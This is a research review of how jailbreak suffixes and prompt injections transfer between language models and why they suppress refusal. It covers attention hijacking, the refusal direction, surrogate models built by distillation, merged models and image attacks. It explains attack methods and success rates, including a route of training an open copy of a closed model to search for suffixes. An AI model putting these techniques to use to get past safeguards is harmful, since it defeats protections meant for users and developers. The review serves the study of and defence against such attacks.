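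Hofer and colleagues tested newer models, using prompt injections instead of harmful requests. They took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models. The strings succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on three larger Qwen models, less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

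They also compared strings optimised for one task with strings optimised for 18 at once. On Qwen3-4B itself, the single-task strings in the transfer test did better, at 61 percent against 48. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 18-task strings did better, at 36 percent against 25. Optimising for many tasks may therefore still help the average string to transfer, even if a lucky single-request string can do just as well.

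Readable attacks again did better. Hofer and colleagues had one language model write injections and revise them based on the target's responses, which needs no access to the target's weights. With GPT-5 as both writer and target, the injections succeeded in under 5 percent of trials. But when the writer wrote general-purpose injections, at least one attempt succeeded on 30 percent of the tasks.

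## What happens inside a model when a suffix works on many requests

The same search produced all of Huang and colleagues' suffixes, but the best worked on most requests while most of the others did far worse. Two research groups have looked inside models for an explanation. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced which parts of the input a model draws on just before it answers. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix moves the model's activations away from refusal.

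### How strong suffixes differ from typical ones

Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

A suffix made for one request usually works on some others, but a typical suffix is far from universal. A good explanation has to account for both facts.

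### The path from the suffix to the template tokens

A chat model updates its vector for each token layer by layer. Part of each update comes from attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. A head gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to one. It then transforms the tokens' vectors and adds them in those proportions.

The model computes each token's vectors from only that token and the ones before it. Since the suffix comes after the request, it cannot change the request's vectors. It can affect refusal only through its own tokens and the ones after them. The chat template tokens come next, and their vectors can depend on both the request and the suffix.

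Ben-Tov and colleagues used two methods to find which path between tokens the jailbreak depends on. One is attention knockout, in which researchers block one group of tokens from drawing on another and run the model again. If the jailbreak then fails, it needed that path. But any large disruption might make a model behave oddly, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of blocking other paths.

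Activation patching tests whether a path through the model is enough to produce a behavior. Researchers record activations during one run and copy them into another, for example from a successful jailbreak into a failed one. If the failed jailbreak now succeeds, the copied activations were enough to change the outcome.

Ben-Tov and colleagues concluded that GCG's effectiveness depends on the path from the suffix to the template tokens, a mechanism they call shallow. The template tokens are the few tokens just before the answer. They are the same for every request, which may explain how one suffix could affect many different requests.

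### The dominance score

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed to measure how much of what a template token takes in comes from the suffix. Attention weights alone would be misleading, because a head can give a token a large weight and still copy little from it. What matters is the vector that each token contributes. At a given layer, the total attention output at position $i$ is

$$\mathbf{o}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\mathbf{c}_{ij},\qquad \mathbf{c}_{ij}=\sum_{h}A^{(h)}_{ij}\,W^{(h)}\mathbf{x}_j ,$$

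where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the vector for token $j$, $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it, and $W^{(h)}$ is the head's transformation. In simplified form, the dominance score of a suffix $s$ is its share of this total, measured along the total's own direction:

$$D_i(s)=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{j\in s}\mathbf{c}_{ij},\ \mathbf{o}_i\big\rangle}{\|\mathbf{o}_i\|^2}.$$

Suppose the total is the vector (10, 0) and the suffix contributes (6, 3). The score is 60/100, or 0.6. The suffix's second component doesn't affect the score, because the other tokens cancel it out.

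GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens to an unusual degree, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

With 1,200 suffixes, a correlation of that size is very unlikely to be chance, but squaring it suggests that differences in dominance account for only about 30 percent of the variation in the universality ranking. The correlation also does not prove that dominance makes a suffix universal, because a search that happened to go well might produce a suffix that scores high on both for some other reason.

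Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's search to favour suffixes with more hijacking. The resulting suffixes were more universal, by a factor of five in the best case, without extra computation. This shows that an attacker can use hijacking as a target when searching for suffixes, as well as to describe suffixes that already work.

### Weakening the largest contributions

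A defence based on the same measurement finds the largest 1 percent of attention contributions to the template tokens while the model processes an input, and weakens them. It doesn't look for gibberish or known strings, so a suffix can't evade it just by being new.

Weakening strong contributions to the template tokens reduced attack success on three models from 60 percent to between 9 and 24 percent, with a small loss of usefulness. This supports the explanation as well as the defence, because if these contributions were only a side effect of a successful jailbreak, weakening them should not have made so much difference.

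The remaining success rate would still matter to an attacker who can try many suffixes. If each suffix worked on 9 percent of requests, independently of the others, at least one of ten would work on 61 percent. Real suffixes tend to succeed on the same requests, so the true figure would probably be lower. An attacker with access to the weights could also search for suffixes with the defence switched on, and might find some that spread their influence over many smaller contributions.

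### Measuring the push away from refusal

Ball and colleagues measured what the suffix does to the model's activations by the end of the input, not where its influence travels. They used Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with three billion, Llama 2 with seven billion and Vicuna with 13 billion. The requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of misuse. Each model had 10,000 suffixes, which gives 990,000 pairs per model of a suffix and a request it was not made for.

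Their three main measurements all use the refusal direction. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be that direction, $\mathbf{a}_i$ the model's activation at the end of request $i$, and $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ its activation at the end of the same request with suffix $j$ attached.

*Refusal connectivity* measures how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction:

$$\langle \mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{r}\rangle .$$

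*Suffix push* is the amount by which the suffix lowers that value:

$$\langle \mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{r}\rangle-\langle \mathbf{a}_{ij},\mathbf{r}\rangle .$$

*Orthogonal shift* covers everything else the suffix does to the activation. If $\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{a}_{ij}-\mathbf{a}_i$ is the whole change, the orthogonal shift is the length of the part of $\mathbf{d}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\left\|\mathbf{d}-\frac{\langle\mathbf{d},\mathbf{r}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}\,\mathbf{r}\right\| .$$

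A suffix that moved the activation directly away from refusal would have a large push and no orthogonal shift. Changing only unrelated features, such as the topic or the language, could produce a large orthogonal shift without any push.

In a first comparison, the three least successful suffixes on each model barely reduced the activation's alignment with the refusal direction, while the three most successful reduced it much more.

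### What predicts success on other requests

To go beyond the extremes, Ball and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates how likely a given suffix is to work on a given request. The 990,000 pairs are not independent, because each suffix appears in 99 of them and each request in 9,900. If a strong suffix happened to have some irrelevant property, an ordinary regression would count its 99 pairs as separate evidence that the property matters.

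A mixed-effects regression deals with this by giving each request its own baseline difficulty and each suffix its own baseline strength. It also accounts for similarities among the 100 suffixes made for the same request.

Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when a feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation for that model. Zero means no relationship, 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and 3 multiplies them by 20. In the first four rows, each feature has its own regression. The last three rows come from one regression with all three features and their interactions. An asterisk marks coefficients that are not statistically significant.

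| Feature | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two requests | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Refusal connectivity | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Suffix push | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity (joint) | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Suffix push (joint) | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
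| Orthogonal shift (joint) | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The first row shows only a weak tendency for suffixes to transfer better between similar requests, such as two requests about malware. That row measures similarity by comparing the model's own activations for the two requests. When a separate model compares the requests' meanings instead, the coefficients fall to between 0.04 and 0.23. By either method, similarity explains at most 5 percent of the variation in success.

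Suffix push is a much better predictor. When each feature is tested alone, it has the largest coefficient on all four models. In the joint regression, it has the largest on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity has a stronger effect. Together, the three features and their interactions explain 50 to 69 percent of the variation on the three larger models, but only 19 percent on Llama 3.2.

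Refusal connectivity matters mainly once the regression controls for push. A request that starts further along the refusal direction needs a stronger push to reach the same point, so the model is more likely to refuse it when the push is equal.

The coefficient for orthogonal shift changes in the opposite way. On Llama 2, it is 2.54 when orthogonal shift is the only predictor but slightly negative in the joint regression. Some suffixes probably move activations further in general, so a large orthogonal shift often comes with a large push. In the joint regression, the effect of orthogonal shift is small and its sign differs between models.

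The Vicuna results need particular caution because Vicuna answers some of the 100 requests without any suffix. Ball and colleagues left such requests out of their charts, but the regressions must include them to reach a total of 990,000 pairs. Some of Vicuna's "successful transfers" are therefore answers it would have given anyway. Those requests probably have low refusal connectivity, which could partly explain why the coefficient is so large (−4.85).

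### How much the push explains

Success can remain unlikely even when its odds increase many times over. On Qwen2.5, the joint regression implies that an average suffix succeeds on an average request about 3 percent of the time, and that increasing push by one standard deviation raises this to 39 percent. By the same calculation, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rises from 0.14 to 0.4 percent.

The comparison between push and similarity also favors push. A researcher can compare two requests before trying any suffix, but measuring push requires running the model on the same request and suffix whose outcome the regression then predicts. By then, the model may already be in a state where it will comply, and a large push may simply be that state measured along the refusal direction. The regression shows that successful suffixes have a common effect on the model, but it doesn't explain why some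 strings produce it and others don't.

Ball and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they changed a feature and measured the result. In one, Vicuna reworded each request in ten ways. Rewordings with higher refusal connectivity had lower success rates, as expected if connectivity makes a request harder to jailbreak, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Vicuna's instructions also allowed it to present requests as hypothetical, which might make a model more willing to answer for reasons unrelated to connectivity.

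In the other experiment, they changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 so that it also rewarded suffix push. They took 20 requests that the model refused without a suffix, made 100 suffixes for each, and tested every suffix on all 20 requests. Suffixes from the original search succeeded on 1.4 percent of the 40,000 suffix-request pairs, and those from the best version of the new search succeeded on 2.1 percent. The versions with the strongest rewards for push did worse than the original.

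Rewarding orthogonal shift instead raised the rate from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, on a smaller set of 2,000 pairs. That is only 24 more successes, which two or three lucky suffixes could have produced. Both results come from the best of six versions, chosen on the same pairs used to score them, so the true gains are probably smaller.

These gains are modest next to those of IRIS, a search by Huang and colleagues that rewards push in another way. On the larger Llama 3, IRIS raised the success of suffixes on their own requests from 2 to 58 percent. The difference suggests that the details of the search matter a lot, and that weak results from one version are little evidence of how important the push is.

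### Between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen2.5 and vice versa. The suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred better.

The regression for transfer to Qwen2.5 gave similar results to the one for Qwen2.5's own suffixes. Success was more likely with a larger push (coefficient 1.34) and less likely with higher refusal connectivity (−1.26). For transfer in the other direction, no feature was statistically significant because there were too few successes to detect a pattern.

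Qwen2.5's suffixes may fail on Llama 3.2 more because Llama 3.2 is hard to jailbreak than because of anything about Qwen2.5. Most suffixes made on Llama 3.2 itself also fail on it. These results therefore don't necessarily show that suffixes transfer from well-protected models to weaker ones as a rule.

### How hijacking could suppress refusal

The two accounts could describe different stages of a single process. The template tokens normally take in information from the request, and some attention heads use it to strengthen the refusal signal. If the suffix dominates what those tokens take in, the signal never builds up, and the activation ends up further from refusal.

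The formula for attention output shows two ways this could happen. For a single head at the last template token, split the contribution to the refusal direction into a part from the request $q$ and a part from the suffix $s$:

$$\sum_{j\in q}A_j\,\langle W\mathbf{x}_j,\mathbf{r}\rangle\;+\;\sum_{j\in s}A_j\,\langle W\mathbf{x}_j,\mathbf{r}\rangle .$$

Because the weights $A_j$ add up to one, a suffix that gets more weight from the heads that detect harm leaves less for the request, and the first sum shrinks. The suffix can also make the second sum negative, which directly counteracts refusal by cancelling the heads' signal.

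Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. They ran 128 refused requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests, while the random strings left it high. With the suffix attached, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, and their contribution fell sharply.

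*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports a broader test covering several models and suffix methods. An attention sink is a token that receives an unusually large share of attention from later tokens. Punctuation, chat template tokens, and tokens in jailbreak suffixes often act as sinks. Strengthening the influence of the suffix's sinks increased attack success by up to 276 percent, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84 percent. According to the paper, the sinks' influence adds up along the refusal direction over the layers and suppresses refusal.

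This experiment is the most direct link between the two accounts because it changes attention and measures the effect on refusal. Like Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence, it changes the supposed cause instead of only comparing suffixes. However, the figures are relative changes in the most favourable cases, so the typical effect is smaller.

Yin, Han and Li (2026) give evidence for the second way in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared refused requests with successful jailbreaks of the same requests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Some heads, mostly in the earliest layers, supported refusal on plain harmful requests but not under attack. In these heads, the tokens that the jailbreak added made a clearly negative contribution.

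Yin and colleagues then imitated the attack without any jailbreak text by subtracting the refusal component from the output of selected attention heads. Changing eight heads made Llama 3 comply with 95 percent of the requests it had refused, and Llama 2 with 82 percent. Changing about 20 randomly chosen heads made them comply with 4 and 10 percent, respectively.

So suppressing a few early heads is enough to stop a model from refusing. This doesn't prove that suffixes work only in this way, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their jailbreaks also mixed GCG suffixes with readable prompts and very long inputs full of examples. Few of the roughly 10,000 attempts met their conditions, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

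Other heads, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly under attack than on the plain request. As a result, even when the jailbreak succeeded, the middle layers kept about 56 percent of their usual activity along the refusal direction on Llama 2 and about 72 percent on Llama 3.

This can be true even though Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal signal fall to the level of harmless requests. Yin and colleagues averaged the size of each head's contribution regardless of its sign, but large positive and negative contributions can cancel out and leave little refusal in the total. A model could therefore still contain plenty of evidence that a request is harmful while the signal that controls its answer is weak.

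If this combined account is right, it explains why the meaning of a request matters so little. A suffix that stops the template tokens from building up a refusal signal doesn't need to interact with the subject of the request. Requests still differ in how strong a signal they produce, so a moderately effective suffix works only on those with a weaker signal, and only the strongest suffixes come close to being universal.

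A direct test would measure dominance and push for the same large collection of suffixes. If dominance works by suppressing refusal, it should predict push, and adding dominance to a prediction of success based on push should improve it little. If adding dominance still improved the prediction a lot, suffixes would have to work partly through some other mechanism.

### One mechanism or several

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that different jailbreaks may succeed by strengthening or suppressing different concepts inside a model. They also argue that the same jailbreak may work differently on requests about violence than on requests about cyberattacks. Averaging over many jailbreaks would hide these differences.

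The method starts from one successful jailbreak and searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the model refuse again. Each change sets one interpretable feature at one token to its value in the plain request, which the model refused. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods often failed even with 20.

The location of these changes fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' account. In the earlier layers, the most important changes were at the user's message tokens, while in the later layers almost all of them were at punctuation and template tokens. Because the jailbreaks came from a large general collection, many kinds of jailbreak may exploit the template tokens, not only GCG suffixes.

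The finding that jailbreaks differ is also less of a problem for universal suffixes than for jailbreaks in general, because a suffix that works on hundreds of unrelated requests has to exploit something those requests have in common. Two such suffixes could still exploit different things, and a correlation of 0.55 is consistent with that.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly at a model size of two billion parameters, and Ball and colleagues at one to 13 billion. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal through the refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but that result doesn't show that a suffix can do the same in large models.

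GCG often fails on larger models. Tan and colleagues found that its success rate on AdvBench fell with size across three models, from half a billion to 20 billion parameters. They suggest that good suffixes are harder to reach through single-token changes in larger models. But the three models came from different developers and the searches were short, so size may not be the reason.

Results within one model family suggest the opposite. Hofer and colleagues found strings using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and those strings still worked 24 to 30 percent of the time on a Qwen model with 235 billion. Whatever the strings exploit is therefore still present in a model nearly sixty times larger. However, the strings made AI agents follow hidden instructions, which may not involve refusal at all.

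A suffix could fail on a large model for at least two reasons. It might not dominate the template tokens, or it might dominate them without stopping the refusal. The second seems especially plausible for models that reason at length before they answer. In these models, the reasoning comes between the template tokens and the answer, and at each token of reasoning the model can draw on the request again and detect the harm.

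Telling these explanations apart requires measuring dominance and push inside the model, because success rates alone cannot distinguish them. Outside researchers could take these measurements on the Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, whose weights are public, but not on GPT-5 or Claude, whose weights are secret.

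## Why attacks carry over between some models and not others

Zou and colleagues proposed checking whether suffixes transfer better to a commercial model when they were developed on an open model trained to imitate it, as Vicuna imitates ChatGPT. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a similar test on open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first measured how well the similarity between two models predicts transfer.

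### Jailbreak strength

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 attack prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

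Write $J_1,\dots,J_{10}$ for the ten scores. A prompt's strength on the source model is their mean, and its success on the target model depends on the highest of them:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}J_k,\qquad \delta=\max_k J_k .$$

The prompt counts as a success if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. This rule is lenient because one harmful answer in ten is enough. But scoring only one answer would have been unreliable, because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

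Only two of the 33 strategies use GCG suffixes, accounting for 626 prompts, or 6 percent of the total. Most of the others are role-play scripts, appeals to authority, requests in code, and rules such as a ban on the word "cannot". The results are therefore mostly about jailbreaks that people or other language models wrote. Angell and colleagues took the GCG strings from earlier research, so the "source" in this experiment is the model on which they measured a prompt's strength.

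### Similarity between models

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded each model's activation at the end of every instruction, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. Then they listed, for each instruction, the 100 others whose activations were closest. Two models are similar if their lists overlap. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of all instruction-neighbour pairs in the two models, the similarity is

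$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

When two models agree on $c$ of the 100 neighbours on average, their score is $c/(200-c)$. Agreement on 50 neighbours gives 0.33, and two random lists would give about 0.005. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which requires agreement on 67 neighbours.

Because the instructions are harmless, the measure does not depend on what the models refuse. It has one small bias in favour of the hypothesis, because Angell and colleagues chose to record activations at the depth that best predicted transfer.

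### Ranking prompts by strength

The measure of transfer is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. For example, suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first and third succeed on the target. The successful prompt is stronger in three of the four possible pairs of one success and one failure, so the AUROC is 0.75.

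No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so similarity looks sufficient but not necessary for this kind of transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though only six of the 20 models are that large, and they form 15 pairs, four of them within one family. The full analysis counts each direction separately to get 380 pairs, but Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, so there are only 190 separate values.

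The AUROC measures how well strength predicts success, not how often attacks succeed. If only the ten strongest of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though nearly all the prompts that worked on the source would fail on the target. Averaging the two directions also hides one-way patterns like the one between Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

Shared ability could also produce some of the agreement. A model that cannot read a code fails on every prompt written in it, so two equally capable models would tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts even if their safety training had nothing in common.

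### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer or only correlates with it, Angell and colleagues used distillation to change how similar the models were. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. Here the teacher was the model they wanted to attack. For each of three teacher-student pairs, they trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without ever sending the teacher a harmful request. They mixed in 5,120 refusals of harmful requests, which the student had written before training, so that it would still refuse such requests.

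Distilling Gemma-2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs (Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 3B). Distillation within a family, such as from an 8B to a 3B Llama, hardly changed similarity.

Angell and colleagues then selected the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. The average was higher after distillation for all three student-teacher pairs and at every cut-off for "strong".

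This supports the similarity account, but another explanation is possible. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same throughout, so the average could rise only because different prompts passed the cut-off on the student. The student may have come to share the teacher's weaknesses, or it may just have become harder to jailbreak, so that only generally powerful prompts still passed. The second is plausible after training on 5,120 refusals. Training a student on a third model's answers would separate the two explanations. If the prompts that passed the cut-off on that student worked just as well on the original teacher, similarity to the teacher would not be the cause. Angell and colleagues report no such comparison. They note that transfer and similarity did not rise in step during training, and suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

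The last experiment bears directly on suffixes. Angell and colleagues ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, making a separate suffix for each request. As in Huang and colleagues' IRIS, the search target was the answer the model gave with its refusal direction erased. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better to the teacher at every cut-off. Each search produced new strings, so the result doesn't come only from re-sorting old prompts, though the cut-off still selects suffixes that were strong on the student. Angell and colleagues also used the "best" checkpoint of each distillation run without explaining how they chose it, which may have exaggerated the gain.

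Preparation for an attack could look worryingly innocent to a company that sells access to a closed model. An attacker could buy the model's answers to thousands of ordinary questions, train an open model on them, and do all the searching for jailbreak suffixes on the open model.

### Attacks on inputs and on representations

A jailbreak suffix is part of a model's input text, while other attacks directly change the model's internal vectors, or representations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, but attacks on representations transfer only if the two models arrange their representations in the same way.

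They begin with a proof about a simplified case. One network turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network holds the same information in rotated form, $\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and makes up for it with $\tilde w=Q^{\top}w$. The rotation cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and a change to the input has the same effect on both. Now add a vector $\boldsymbol\delta$ to the internal representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\boldsymbol\delta$, but the second's changes by

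$$\tilde w\cdot\boldsymbol\delta=w\cdot(Q\boldsymbol\delta).$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the average magnitude of its effect on the second is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first. That is 1.2 percent for a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors. The effect is also in the wrong direction half the time.

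The proof explains why an attack on representations can fail even between models that behave identically. It is less informative about suffixes because it assumes that the networks compute the same function. Real models do not, and whether a suffix transfers between them depends on how much they agree on strange inputs.

Still, the proof helps clarify what "similar" means. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so these two networks would score a perfect 1 on Angell and colleagues' measure of shared neighbours. Text attacks can transfer perfectly between networks that are similar in this way even when attacks on representations don't transfer at all, because attacks on representations also require the coordinates to match.

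The cleanest experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Patterns added to the image worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to find them, while patterns added to an inner layer worked much less well on new ones.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, strings of freely adjustable vectors that take the place of words. Soft prompts optimised on one model almost never worked on a model from a different developer or family, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets. In these versions, the activations for a given text pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 is identical), compared with below 0.05 between independently developed models. A second measure, which ignores rotation, was as high as 0.99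 even between some independent models, so it would have predicted this kind of transfer poorly.

The evidence for a contrast with text attacks is weaker for language models than for classifiers, because Gupta and colleagues took their text comparison from the 2023 results on commercial models instead of running GCG on the same models. Text suffixes also often failed to transfer in the 13-model test, and the soft prompts were unreliable even on their own source models.

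### Image jailbreaks

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why an image optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, fails on others. Groups led by Schaeffer and by Rando independently found this in 2024. Optimising the image on eight models at once did not help.

Many vision-language models join an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture therefore affects the language model more like a change to its internal vectors than like text. Each projector has its own geometry, so a picture tuned to one has little of its intended effect through another.

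Researchers ran GCG on two vision-language models at a time and tried the resulting text suffixes on 14 others, without images. A single suffix could succeed on every request to one model and none to another, and it tended to do better on models built around the same language model as the source. The vision component made little difference. The researchers then compared how the models represented the same photographs just after the projector, and found no two models alike. Finally, they skipped the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors that the language model receives. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the projector was the obstacle.

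The theory could become circular. Pixels are inputs too, and Gupta and colleagues count them as inputs when they discuss image classifiers. If researchers decide that an attack "really" targets representations only after it has failed to transfer, no result could contradict the theory. They can avoid this problem by first measuring how similar two models' image representations are, then predicting transfer from that.

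A later attack, from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows that images can transfer after all. The method optimises one image on a single model, Qwen2-VL, while randomly rotating, resizing and moving it. It penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and rewards answers with roughly the right meaning, whereas earlier attacks aimed at exact words. In use, the attacker also adds text to the request telling the model how to begin its answer. The table gives success rates on AdvBench in percent.

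| Model | No attack | Added text only | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (source) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on LLaVA, so the 93 percent success rate there provides hardly any evidence about images. The image mattered a great deal on the other three targets. Without the random changes and the smoothing, the attack succeeded on only 2 percent of requests to Qwen2.5-VL and 9 percent of those to GLM.

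With those constraints, letter-like shapes appeared in the image. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because developers train vision-language models of all kinds to read text in pictures. If so, the result contradicts the blanket claim that image jailbreaks do not transfer, but it fits the broader idea that an attack transfers when it uses features both models have learned to process in the same way. An unconstrained search does not favor such features, since exploiting quirks of the source model reduces the loss just as well.

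The attack had much less effect on commercial models. On a milder set of requests, it raised the success rate from 26 to 39 percent on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28 to 42 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6 to 16 percent on Claude 3 Haiku.

### Models merged from the same base

If similarity drives transfer, it should be strongest between models that are variants of one another. Model merging produces many such variants. Developers start from one base model, fine-tune copies of it for different tasks, and combine the copies by adding up the changes to their weights. With base weights $\theta_0$ and changes $\Delta_k$, a merged model has the weights

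$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_0+\sum_k\alpha_k\Delta_k .$$

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, looked for suffixes that work on merged models the attacker has never seen. Their search alternates between two steps. It improves the suffix against the current merged model, then changes the mixing weights $\alpha$ to find the merged model that resists the suffix best:

$$\min_{s}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}\big(q+s,\theta(\alpha)\big).$$

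Researchers fine-tuned five copies of each of six base models, merged three copies to search for suffixes, and merged the other two as the target, repeating this for all ten ways of dividing the copies. The suffixes succeeded on 61 percent of requests to merged versions of Llama 2 13B and 89 percent for DeepSeek's 7B model, with the other four base models in between. None of the merged models complied without a suffix. GCG suffixes made using only the base model succeeded 11 to 24 percent of the time. For Llama 2 7B, the suffixes found on merged models also succeeded 57 to 69 percent of the time on models merged by five other methods.

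The "single suffix" in the title refers to using one suffix across models. The search finds a new suffix for each request $q$, so the experiment tests transfer between models, not universality across requests.

The suffixes worked much less well when Zhe and colleagues tried them on merged models with a different base, as the similarity account predicts. Zhe and colleagues also trace the weakness to the base model's original pretraining. But the six "pretrained" bases are chat models, such as Llama 2 Chat, that had already been through safety training. The merged models share both the pretraining and the safety training with their base, so the experiment cannot show which one the suffixes exploit.

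Similarity alone does not easily explain their finding that the fine-tuned copies were much less vulnerable to the suffixes than the merged models, although both came from the same base. Merging itself probably weakened the refusal training. So even among closely related models, the success rate depends heavily on how well protected the target is.

### Transfer to frontier models

The description of a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It does not name the research. The guest, Matt Fredrikson, runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI. He co-wrote the 2023 suffix paper, which fits the description well, and a 2025 paper on transferable attacks against closed vision-language models. If the description refers to the 2023 paper, the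 "frontier systems" were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, so the remark is not evidence about current models.

*JailBound* (2026) provides better evidence. Attack prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 17.5 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9 percent on GPT-5.1 and 47.5 percent on Gemini 3 Pro, all commercial models from late 2025. These rates are far higher than in Hofer and colleagues' tests, where GCG strings from a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Hofer and colleagues tested prompt injections, which are a different kind of attack. How much the attack contributed also depends on how often the models answer the same requests without it, and a high success rate for an optimised prompt does not necessarily mean that gibberish suffixes transfer.

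*JailBound* also compares two ways of choosing prompts: favouring those that score highest on the source model, or those from regions where its safety behaviour is most sensitive. The second did better on every commercial model, with 21.3 percent against 13.7 percent on Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts optimised most aggressively on the source may have relied more on its quirks, which would limit how well strength on the source predicts transfer.

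Gibberish suffixes appear to carry over less well. *TAO-Attack* (2026) presents an improved search method that used 25 requests to find one universal suffix on Vicuna-7B. On a test set that included those 25 requests, the suffix succeeded 82 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. It may have worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna is partly a copy of that model, or simply because GPT-3.5 is easy to jailbreak. In Luo and Han's tests, GPT-3.5 often complied without any suffix.

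### What predicts transfer

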